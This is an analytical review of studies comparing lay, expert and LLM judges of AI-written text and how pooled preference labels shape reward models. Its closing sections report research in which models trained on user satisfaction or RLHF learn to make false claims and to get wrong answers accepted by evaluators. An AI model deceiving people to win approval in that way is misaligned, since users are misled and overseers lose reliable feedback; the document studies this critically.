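Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report what looks like a second experiment with the same result. By majority vote, 28 expert judges preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs when the AI had only a prompt, but preferred the AI excerpt in 62.2% of pairs after fine-tuning. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI excerpt in 56% of pairs with only a prompt and 69% after fine-tuning.

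This is almost certainly the same data as in the first version of the larger study. The imitated authors, models, number of pairs, ethics approval number and experts' kappas all match. Three experts and five lay judges answered two questions about each of 240 pairs, which makes 3,840 judgments, the same total as in that first version. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence. The 82.7% figure is higher than the 73% of individual choices because majority voting amplifies a preference. If three readers vote independently and each prefers the human text 73% of the time, the human text wins the majority about 82% of the time.

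The 2026 paper also analyzes the reasons readers wrote for their choices. Lay judges tended to praise writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images.

As in Xu and colleagues' study, length and the rating form may explain part of this difference. Experts wrote 126 words on average, while lay judges wrote 79. The form asked everyone to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, so a reader who writes that a text "flows well" is answering the question. Experts saw the same form and sometimes used the same words, so the instructions alone can't explain the difference.

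In one case, an expert and a lay judge seem to have noticed the same style but weighted it differently. Both compared a human version of the coming-out story with one by the fine-tuned model, which was full of slang and digressions. The expert chose the AI version because it had a distinctive voice and brought the character to life. The lay judge found its conversational style hard to follow, had to reread it, and chose the simpler human version. These choices are the reverse of the overall pattern.

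Another lay judge complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace. Chakrabarty and Dhillon call this understandable but point out that Wallace is known for such sentences. The complaint missed the point of the task if the judge was comparing style, but a judge comparing the quality of two anonymous excerpts had no reason to excuse long sentences as a famous author's style.

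Experts didn't always apply the criteria they believed in. The researchers later interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them cases in which they had preferred AI text. One admitted that they had looked mainly for readability and worried that they had picked the easier excerpt over the more original one. The writer said this after learning that an AI had written the text, which may have influenced the explanation. Still, some experts may choose more like lay readers than their written reasons suggest.

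### Fitting a model to each reader

Researchers can fit weights to each reader's choices, as Cao and colleagues did for LLM judges, instead of asking readers for their reasons. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) did this for 101 readers and 1,471 stories from five existing datasets.

The researchers described each story by 17 features a computer can measure, such as sentence length, how positive the mood is and how evenly the text covers its themes. For each reader, they trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict which of two stories the reader had scored higher. They then used an algorithm to sort the readers into two clusters by how heavily each reader's model relied on each feature.

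Most lay readers fell into one cluster, whose models relied on sentence length, grammatical complexity, vocabulary variety and readability. Most experts fell into the other, whose models relied more on the range of themes, variation in sentence length, the variety of rhetorical devices, and mood. The algorithm had no information about who was an expert, so Marco and colleagues take the split as evidence that lay and expert readers have different priorities.

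The two groups had read different things, however.

| Readers | What they rated | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses of about 80 words, from public film databases or a small AI model | 7 points |
| 10 crowd raters | Stories written from one-sentence prompts, mostly by early AI systems | 5 points |
| 10 creative writing students | Stories about a comic fight with a pterodactyl | 10 points |
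| 7 critics and writers | *New Yorker* stories and AI stories with the same plots | 14 yes-or-no questions |
| 6 critics | Synopses of about 600 words by the novelist Patricio Pron or GPT-4 | 7 points |

A model can rely only on features that vary among the texts it was trained on. An 80-word synopsis has about three sentences, which leaves little room for several themes or changes of mood. The synopses that the business students read contained fewer than two kinds of rhetorical device on average, while the stories in the *New Yorker* comparison contained about ten. If the critics had rated the short synopses, their models might well have been in the lay cluster too. The creative writing students were split between the clusters, which Marco and colleagues interpret as a sign of intermediate expertise. But these students also read different stories from everyone else, and each rated only 13,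 which is very few for a model with 17 features.

The same problem affects how often each group preferred AI writing. The business students preferred it 58% of the time, and the critics who read the *New Yorker* stories 2% of the time. But the students compared a small model's writing with lightly edited database entries, while the critics judged chatb
ots' writing against some of the most carefully chosen fiction in America.

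It is also unclear what the lay readers liked about the features in their cluster. A random forest's importance scores show that a feature mattered, but not whether readers wanted more or less of it, so Marco and colleagues inferred the direction from the kind of text each group preferred. The AI synopses had longer sentences than the human ones (28 words to 25), and the business students leaned towards the AI, so the paper concludes that lay readers value elaborate sentences. But the students might have preferred those synopses for other reasons, and the lay judges in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study often praised simple, straightforward writing. The vocabulary figures are also unreliable, because some of the averages are negative, which is impossible for a measure that divides a word count by a number of segments.

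Applying the method to readers who judged the same texts would avoid most of these problems, and researchers could do this with the published judgments from the study of 516 general readers. Each general reader made only about 18 judgments, too few to fit 17 weights per person, but researchers could fit one set of weights for the general readers and another for the trained readers. They could then refit the weights on random halves of each group. If the weights differed much more between the groups than between halves of the same group, the difference would probably not be due to noise or the choice of stories.

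## Do experts agree with one another?

Experts often disagree with one another, although studies that compare lay raters with experts usually treat the experts' ratings as correct. The poets who rated students' haiku had a single-rater reliability of only 0.33, and professional translators who judged the same passages had a kappa of about 0.2. When a lay rater and an expert pick different answers, another expert might have agreed with the lay rater. How much a developer can rely on an expert's label therefore depends on why experts disagree.

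### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate AI answers to messages about mental health problems. The researchers wrote the messages, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each supplied 90 answers. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing the rubric and practicing on examples. Then each separately scored all 360 answers on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

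The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_rest)

V_answers is how much the answers differ in ways the raters agree on. V_raters is the variation in the raters' average strictness. V_rest is the remaining variation, which includes noise and disagreements about particular answers. If the raters always gave identical scores, the ICC would be 1. By a common guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

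| Factor | ICC | Average, rater A | Average, rater B | Average, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
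| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores helps, but the reliability of the average is still only 0.22 for boundaries and 0.56 for active listening.

Some of the disagreement was systematic. Rater A scored answers higher than rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. The largest gap was on boundaries, how clearly an answer explains the chatbot's limits and when to seek professional help. Rater C gave 92% of the answers a 2. Random errors wouldn't produce gaps that large over 360 answers, so the raters must have applied different standards.

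They may still have ranked the answers similarly. Suppose one rater gives three answers scores of 3, 4 and 5, and another gives them 1, 2 and 3. They agree perfectly about the order, but their ICC is 0.33 and their Krippendorff's alpha for numerical scores is zero. For boundaries, alpha was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But the ICC for the same factor was slightly positive, so on average their scores rose and fell together a little. The researchers also point out that when rater A gave a 4 for boundaries, rater C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Rater C gave a 2 to almost everything, so this is very weak evidence that their scores moved in opposite directions.

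By a rough calculation from the published averages, removing differences in strictness would raise the ICC for boundaries from 0.087 to between 0.2 and 0.3. Since strictness doesn't affect preference labels, the psychiatrists would probably agree more when choosing the better answer than when scoring each one, but their agreement could still be poor.

According to the paper's abstract, suicide and self-harm produced more disagreement than any other category. The researchers measured disagreement as the average distance of each score from the mean of the three raters. This was 0.598 points for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, but it was higher than both for hallucinations, at 0.602. Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had the lowest figure, 0.461. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the researchers seem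 to have picked two categories near the extremes out of ten, which makes a small p-value easier to get. The ten answers with the most disagreement are better evidence for the abstract's claim. Seven of them were about suicide or self-harm, compared with the two we would expect if disagreement were spread evenly.

### Three clinical outlooks

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for about an hour. Rater A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that avoided harm. Rater B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make the user close the chat. Rater C emphasized culture and context, because advice that suits one community may be wrong for another.

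The interviews explain the gap on boundaries well. Rater C gave high marks only if the answer reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues attribute the gap to a disagreement about values that more training would not resolve. The raters may also have interpreted the rubric differently. It requires a "clear role statement" for a 4, which Rater C seems to have read more literally. The psychiatrists could probably agree on whether an answer contains such a statement, even if they still disagreed about whether it should.

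The outlooks explain the harm scores less well. The paper describes rater C as seeing the most potential for harm, because rater C gave the highest scores on both harm factors. But a 5 in the rubric means no foreseeable harm, so rater C judged the answers to be safer than the other raters did. Rater B was the strictest on harm, even though rater A was the one who put safety first. Either the outlooks don't predict scores as neatly as the paper suggests, or someone misread the scale, which would be an error rather than a difference in outlook.

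Interviews after the fact can also make ratings seem more principled than they were. For a stronger test, the researchers could have written down each psychiatrist's outlook first, used it to predict their scores on new answers, and checked the predictions.

### What three raters can show

The study's estimates are precise for these three psychiatrists but very imprecise for psychiatrists in general. The overall ICC of 0.269 has a narrow confidence interval (0.245 to 0.293), but the interval accounts only for chance in which answers were chosen, not in which raters were chosen. If strictness is normally distributed among raters, the 95% confidence interval for its spread, based on a random sample of three, runs from about half the observed value to six times that value.

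The researchers chose these three raters for their different specialties, patients and theoretical orientations, not at random, which may have produced more disagreement than a typical panel would show. With only one rater for each outlook, we can't separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person, so we don't know whether another psychiatrist who puts safety first would score like rater C.

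Nobody rated the same answer twice, so the study can't show how much of V_rest was noise. An expert's own judgments can vary a lot. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists saw the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline diagnosis, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Jafari and colleagues fairly call their result an existence proof, and they ask others to replicate it. They show that three qualified people can study the same rubric together and still apply very different standards, but they don't show that psychiatry is divided into three schools or that most of the disagreement was principled.

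### Clinicians with a shared checklist

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) found much better agreement on the same dangerous subject. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom showed some risk of suicide, and three clinicians rated each conversation. They filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear question about suicidal thoughts. The researchers combined the items into ratings on five dimensions of safety. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77.

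All six worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. They trained together and got feedback after every 30 conversations, so they were applying a standard their employer had given them. Agreement was much lower on an earlier version of the test, where clinicians matched one another on 36% to 48% of ratings, depending on the dimension (*VERA-MH Concept Paper*, 2025). *VERA-MH* (2026), a later paper on the same test, attributes the good agreement between clinicians and LLM judges partly to narrower questions.

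Even with the checklist, the three clinicians were unanimous on only 75% of ratings. When two of them differed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The scoring rule makes such large disagreements easy because the worst item determines the rating for the whole dimension. A clinician who notices a missing crisis line can give the lowest rating to an answer that would otherwise get the highest.

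Experts also agree more on some properties than on others, as the communication experts did in the study by Kumar and colleagues. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 AI replies to people seeking emotional support. Their kappa was 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsing, so a single overall figure for expert agreement can hide large differences between properties.

### Filling in what the question leaves out

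Experts may also disagree because they fill in missing details differently. Rater B told the interviewers that the same answer might help one patient and harm another, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed ratings of answers by 186 physicians for HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. Usually two physicians judged whether an answer met a given written criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of judgments were "met", that implies a kappa of a little under 0.4.

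A separate group of physicians had labeled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. The disagreement rate was nearly the same for questions with no uncertainty (13.2%) and those where the medicine itself was uncertain (13.4%), perhaps because physicians agreed that the answer should admit medical uncertainty. The rate was 28.0% when the question was ambiguous or left out information, such as the age of a patient with a fever. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

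Unlike the psychiatrists, these physicians differed little in strictness, which accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels. The paper attributes another 15.8% to the criterion and the remaining 81.8% to the individual case. That remainder includes differences between good and bad answers that the physicians agreed on, so not all of it is disagreement.

Programmers also fill gaps in different ways. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 73 people with computer science degrees and software backgrounds compared 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solved the same problem but differed in one property. Three people rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). The table shows the average difference between two people's ratings of the same pair.

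| Property | What differed | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting | How much explanation the code contained | 1.93 |
| Modularity | How far the code was split into small, reusable parts | 1.81 |
| Complexity | How much time or memory the program needed | 1.67 |
| Readability | How easy the code was to understand | 1.49 |

Two people who picked numbers from 0 to 5 at random would differ by 1.94 on average, so the programmers may have agreed about comments little more than they would by chance. But the gap expected by chance depends on which numbers people tend to use. If many readability ratings were 2 or 3, for example, the smaller gap for readability could arise without any more agreement. The researchers chose not to calculate an agreement statistic because they considered the preferences subjective.

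One pair was two programs for generating Fibonacci numbers, one with few comments and one with a comment for almost every step. Of three programmers, one strongly preferred the heavily commented version and the other two preferred the sparse one. The screen displayed how the programs differed, so the disagreement can't have come from some of them missing the difference. They may have had different tastes, or imagined different readers, since comments on every line would help a student but annoy a colleague. Some of them may also have clicked carelessly.

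Mokhova and colleagues looked for raters' unstated assumptions in 20 pairs that differed in complexity. Some raters assumed typical inputs and others assumed the worst case. Given two programs that find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, one programmer chose the more efficient version because the other would take too many steps on a large input. On a similar pair, another programmer chose the simpler version because the task required only the divisor. Raters also considered properties other than complexity, and one mainly cited the quality of the comments.

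The researchers chose these 20 pairs because at least one programmer had disagreed with GPT-5, and GPT-5 made some of the assumptions itself. The examples show how a missing detail can lead to disagreement, but not how often this happened among the programmers. To measure that, researchers could state the input size and intended reader for half of the pairs and see whether the gaps shrink.

### Journalists and climate scientists

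Unlike the psychiatrists, the experts in *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) came from two professions. Three journalists and three climate scientists rated the credibility of 50 popular articles about climate and the environment. Two groups that the researchers treated as crowds rated the same articles. One was 49 students from journalism and media schools, and the other was 26 freelancers from Upwork.

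Experts within each profession agreed fairly well with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83 among the journalists and 0.75 among the scientists, compared with 0.44 and 0.48 in the two crowds. The table shows how well the groups' average ratings matched, using 15 crowd raters. The last column corrects for attenuation, with alpha as the reliability of one rater.

| Groups | Correlation | Corrected for noise |
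|---|---|---|
| Crowd and journalists | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Journalists and scientists | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Crowd and scientists | 0.72 | 0.79 |

A company that used the journalists as its standard would conclude that 15 crowd raters can replace experts. If it used the scientists instead, it would find a clear gap that more crowd raters wouldn't close, since the correlation was no higher with 25. By the journalists' standard, the crowd even did better than the climate scientists. Agreement with experts therefore means little unless we know which experts were used. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 50 articles and three people from each profession.

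The experts' written reasons suggest why the professions differed. Journalists most often mentioned the publication's reputation, while scientists more often mentioned evidence and accuracy. All three journalists gave a BBC article 5 out of 5, and one cited the BBC's brand. All three scientists gave it a 3, and one objected that "hothouse" in the headline suggested runaway warming, which can't happen on Earth. The scientists judged a Daily Wire article about a study more favorably than the journalists did. One scientist called it reasonable reporting, while journalists complained about the lack of original reporting and the conservative outlet's record. Experts explained only about half of their ratings, so these reasons may not represent the rest.

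The journalists weren't science journalists, and may have relied on reputation because they couldn't check the science. In that respect they were lay raters, which could be why the crowd's ratings matched theirs so well. But some differences seem to come from different aims. A scientist gave one short news report a 3 because it offered no insight, while the journalists gave it a 5, presumably because such reports are supposed to stick to the facts.

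### When an expert label can count as correct

The consequences of expert disagreement depend on whether the experts share a profession and a standard, belong to rival schools within one profession, or come from several professions with different aims.

Spring Health's clinicians come closest to sharing a professional standard. When experts agree on what they are looking for, most of their remaining disagreements are likely to be slips and borderline cases, and a majority vote removes many of them. A developer can then reasonably treat the majority answer as the correct answer to the question on the form. But agreement doesn't show that the question is the right one, because colleagues who trained together can share a mistake.

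When a profession has rival schools, averaging ratings can produce a label that no expert believes. If rater A gives an answer a 4 for boundaries and rater C gives it a 2, the average is 3. In the rubric, a 3 means that the answer had a partial disclaimer and was slightly too directive, but neither rater thinks that. A majority vote favors whichever school has more members on the panel. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they rate and keeping it with each score. The label can then count as correct by one school's standards, but not for the profession as a whole. Before concluding that there are rival schools, researchers should supply any missing facts and repeat some ratings. Diederich's study of essay graders is better evidence for schools than the psychiatrists' ratings, because it had 53 readers and found groups of them who graded alike.

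Experts from different professions may each be right about a different question. The BBC article could come from a reliable outlet and follow the conventions of good reporting but still have a misleading headline. A company should ask climate scientists whether a claim about the climate is true, and journalists whether a report meets journalistic standards. Combining their scores into one "credibility" label would hide the problem with the headline, because the BBC's reputation would raise the score.

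## What happens when lay and expert labels are pooled?

A reward model trained on pooled labels also merges conflicting judgments into one score. Few developers choose the rule for merging them, and the result can depend on answers that neither group likes best.

### A reward model as a vote count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as whether the rater is a doctor. It proves that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula on labels affected by hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers.

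In the earlier cough example, answer A was friendly but wrong about the duration, and answer B was accurate but dense. Suppose a third answer, C, is accurate but longer than B and full of medical terms. Lay raters make up 60% of the pool and rank the answers A, B, C. Experts make up the other 40% and rank them B, C, A, because only A contains an error. All raters are perfectly consistent, and the developer collects the same number of labels for each pair of answers.

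| Answer | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

When each answer gets a single score, B scores highest, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. This is because everyone prefers B to C, but only 60% prefer A to C. If we set A's score at 0, the best fit gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The formula then predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A, but only 40% do.

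If the developer removes C, A beats B by 60 to 40, though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. A also wins if the developer keeps C but collects more than twice as many labels comparing A with B as for each of the other pairs.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that near-copies of an answer have a similar effect. Chatbots often give the same answer several times in slightly different words. Suppose there are four versions of A, and raters who compare two of them split evenly. Each version then has 2.7 wins and B has 2.6, so the repetition puts A back on top.

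The Borda count favors answers that few raters rank low, whether or not they are accurate. The accurate answer, B, won in the original example, but if lay raters had ranked the answers A, C, B, then A would have won with 1.2 and B would have come last with 0.8. Lay raters who wanted A to win could get this result by pretending to prefer C to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention this kind of incentive to misreport as a weakness of the method, though a crowd rater who sees one pair at a time would find it hard to exploit.

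Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues show that this leads to a different rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C, so A comes first, B second and C last. This is the lay ranking, and it would stay the same even if the experts reversed all their choices.

The Borda result assumes unlimited labels, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models learn from a small sample of comparisons and have to score answers that nobody has rated, so their rankings only approximate a Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model with fixed features can depart from the Borda count so badly that it scores an answer above one that every rater prefers. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

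### How much each group cares

A vote count also doesn't measure how much raters care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of benefit from reading about the grants, and 20% gain 50 points. Users gain 9.2 points on average, but 80% of the labels favor leaving the grants out.

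Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover an answer's average benefit across raters from their choices alone, however many choices there are. Suppose a doctor prefers an answer with a warning because leaving it out would be dangerous, while a lay rater prefers the answer without it because the warning sounds slightly cold. Their two labels cancel out, even though the doctor's preference is stronger. It would help if developers also recorded how strong each preference is.

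The researchers also tested pooling on real labels. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each kind of label and a third on both kinds of label, unmarked. They then tested the models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Labels used for training | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Matched raters on which answer was more helpful |
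|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of its accuracy in judging helpfulness, but it ranked the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the trick prompts, far more often than the harmlessness model did. These raters followed different instructions, so their criteria differed. Finding out whether lay and expert labels conflict as sharply requires a dataset in which both groups rate the same answers.

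### Two crowd raters and two experts per pair

The MultiPref dataset has 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two crowd raters and two experts judged each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses the dataset to measure how much the choice of raters matters.

Each group had only two raters, so it often had no majority. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd raters agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Each group could prefer either answer or call a tie. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Across all pairs, the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how Jha resolved disagreements within groups.

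The 9.2% may include noise, so it doesn't measure how often lay people and experts want different things. Two experts who judged the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, and Jha doesn't report how often two lay groups or two expert groups would name opposite winners.

To see why that comparison matters, suppose that lay raters and experts don't differ at all, and that on every pair each rater has a two-thirds chance of picking the more popular answer, a one-sixth chance of picking the other and a one-sixth chance of declaring a tie. The table compares what we would then expect with what Jha found.

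| | No difference between groups | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts disagree | 50% | 50.1% |
| Both groups are unanimous | 25% | 27.6% |
| Of those pairs, different verdicts | 20% | 23.6% |
| Of those pairs, opposite winners | 10% | 9.2% |

Four interchangeable raters would produce almost the same figures, but this doesn't prove that the groups are alike. Unanimous verdicts are more common on easy pairs, where chance reversals should be rarer than 10%. Some of the 9.2% may therefore reflect a real difference between lay raters and experts, but we can't tell how much.

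Jha's other dataset, MT-Bench, allows a rough comparison between two groups that were not crowd workers: the people who created the benchmark and experts they recruited. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time, close to the 9.2% for the crowd and experts in MultiPref. The questions and models were different, but the similar rates are another reason not to attribute MultiPref's rate to expertise.

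Anyone with the MultiPref labels could run a better test by checking whether the disagreement rate between crowd raters and experts is higher than the average of the rates within the two groups. A higher rate would mean that the groups choose differently, though possibly only because one is noisier.

### Why the raters disagreed

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref, without separating crowd raters from experts. Raters picked different winners on about 39% of pairs, leaving out pairs where everyone's preference was slight. Three of the researchers then read 50 of these pairs and recorded likely causes, often more than one per pair. They listed length for 38% of the pairs, formatting for 20%, unclear questions for 20% and errors in an answer for 14%.

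The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference rather than rater mistakes. Their method doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because they inferred the causes from the answers and no rater judged the same pair twice. If one answer has 356 words and the other 53, as in one of their examples, length is an obvious explanation for any disagreement, even if one rater clicked at random. Their low figure for errors may also be an underestimate, since a reader without the relevant expertise could miss a factual error just as the raters did.

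Whatever causes raters to disagree, a reward model would ideally give two answers similar scores when raters are divided and very different scores when they agree. The researchers used the gap between scores to guess which pairs had strongly divided raters. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the guesses scored 0.438 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on every individual label and 0.458 for one trained on majority votes. Both are below chance, so a developer can't rely on the gap to find the pairs where pooling has hidden a dispute.

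### Six models or twenty

Despite this disagreement, Jha got the same ranking of the six models in MultiPref from the crowd's labels as from the experts'. A ranking averages thousands of labels, so reversals that favor a model on some pairs largely cancel those that hurt it on others.

The differences between expert and crowd labels don't cancel completely. Switching from experts to the crowd changed individual models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Neighboring models are more likely to swap places when they are closer together. The closest two in this ranking were 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that they had a 38% chance of swapping.

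A longer ranking fits more models into the same range of win rates, so swaps are more likely. Jha estimated the chance that at least one model would change places, assuming evenly spaced models and shifts of the same typical size.

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbors | Chance of at least one change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

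To check the method, Jha also resampled the real data, and the ranking changed in 28% of the resamples. This matches the first row, but that row assumes evenly spaced models, and the six real models weren't evenly spaced. With their actual gaps, the same calculation gives roughly a 60% chance of a change, so the method may overstate the shifts. If the shifts were half as large, the chance of a change would fall to about 34% for ten models but would still be about 98% for twenty. Public rankings such as Arena's often have far more than twenty models, so some of their positions almost certainly depend on who voted. Most of the changes would be swaps between near-equals, which matter little to a buyer but a good deal to a company advertising first place.

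The shifts in win rates don't show that the groups have different criteria either, because a difference in noise could produce both of Jha's results, the shifts and the stable ranking. A noisier group pulls every model's win rate towards 50%, which lowers the best models' rates and raises the worst models' without changing the order.

### LLM judges and the crowd

Jha also tested whether an LLM judge's rate of agreement with people depends on which people it is compared with, using three judges and a sample of 2,500 answer pairs from MultiPref. Jha showed each judge every pair twice, once in each order. The table covers only the pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict both times.

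| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd. When Jha included the pairs on which a judge gave contradictory verdicts, the gaps shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three were no longer clearly different from zero. Answer order and reply format affected the judges more. The least consistent judge reversed its verdict on 44.6% of pairs when the answers were swapped. In a separate check, changing only the required reply format altered more than half of a judge's ratings.

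Jha suggests that these models may have learned the crowd's taste from crowd labels during training, but has no record of what went into that training. A more mundane explanation is that the crowd's verdicts were less noisy and so easier to agree with. Jha dropped a version of this explanation because it predicted a larger gap for more consistent judges, and theirs was smaller. With only three judges, that trend is weak evidence against it. Measuring how often the crowd's members agreed with each other would be more informative.

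*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) reports a larger gap. Ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay users for each field compared two OpenAI models' answers to 25 questions about diet or mental health. GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

| | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and lay users | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

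GPT-4 agreed with the experts less often than they agreed with one another, so noise in the experts' ratings probably doesn't explain all of the gap. The written reasons suggest that GPT-4 and the experts used different criteria. GPT-4 tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts often wanted short answers that a client could follow. GPT-4 also overlooked problems that the experts considered serious. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it used a few vague symptoms to tell someone what condition they probably had.

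The paper gives a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference between lay users and experts, which seems too low. Every figure for GPT-4 is a multiple of 4%, as it would be if each were based on 25 questions. GPT-4 would then have matched the lay users on 20 diet questions and the dietitians on 16. A gap of four questions could easily be due to chance, though the gap in mental health is in the same direction.

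Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four points in each field and lowered its agreement with lay users by four. Each four-point change is a difference of one question, so this is very weak evidence that such a prompt works.

LLM judges can also hide disagreement among human raters. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found that an LLM judge picked a winner on 73.8% of the pairs that divided human raters and 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed. If a developer uses a judge like this to produce more training labels, the labels will look equally decisive whether or not people would agree on them.

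### Answers that only look right

Pooling is riskier when lay raters can't check the answers, because they then choose by clarity, confidence, length and tone. A reward model trained on these choices can score a confident wrong answer as highly as a confident right one. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* notes that reward models often give more weight to length or agreement with the user than to factual correctness, and attributes this largely to raters who can't judge the answers reliably.

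Adding a few experts to the pool may not be enough to correct lay raters' errors. Suppose lay raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a plain right one 65% of the time, and experts do so 10% of the time. If experts supply a tenth of the labels, 59.5% of all labels still favor the wrong answer. Experts would have to supply more than 27% of the labels for a majority to favor the right one.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured what can happen when a chatbot learns to please people who can't check its claims. In a simulated shop, a customer who can see only the prices asks an AI assistant for a product with a particular feature. The assistant has some or all of the product details. The researchers compared a small language model, Llama-3-8b, before and after training for users' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant said that the cheapest product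 had the feature.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant claimed in most cases that the feature was there, whatever its information showed. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability the model assigned to each claim being true. These estimates changed less than its claims did, so the training seems mainly to have weakened the link between the two. The shop is an extreme case because the training rewarded satisfaction before the customer could discover the truth. A person who asks about a cough eventually finds out whether the answer was right, but usually long after rating it.

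*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is better known but harder to interpret. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. One version of the training used a reward model based on votes from Arena. Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In a similar test with programs, the share of wrong programs accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

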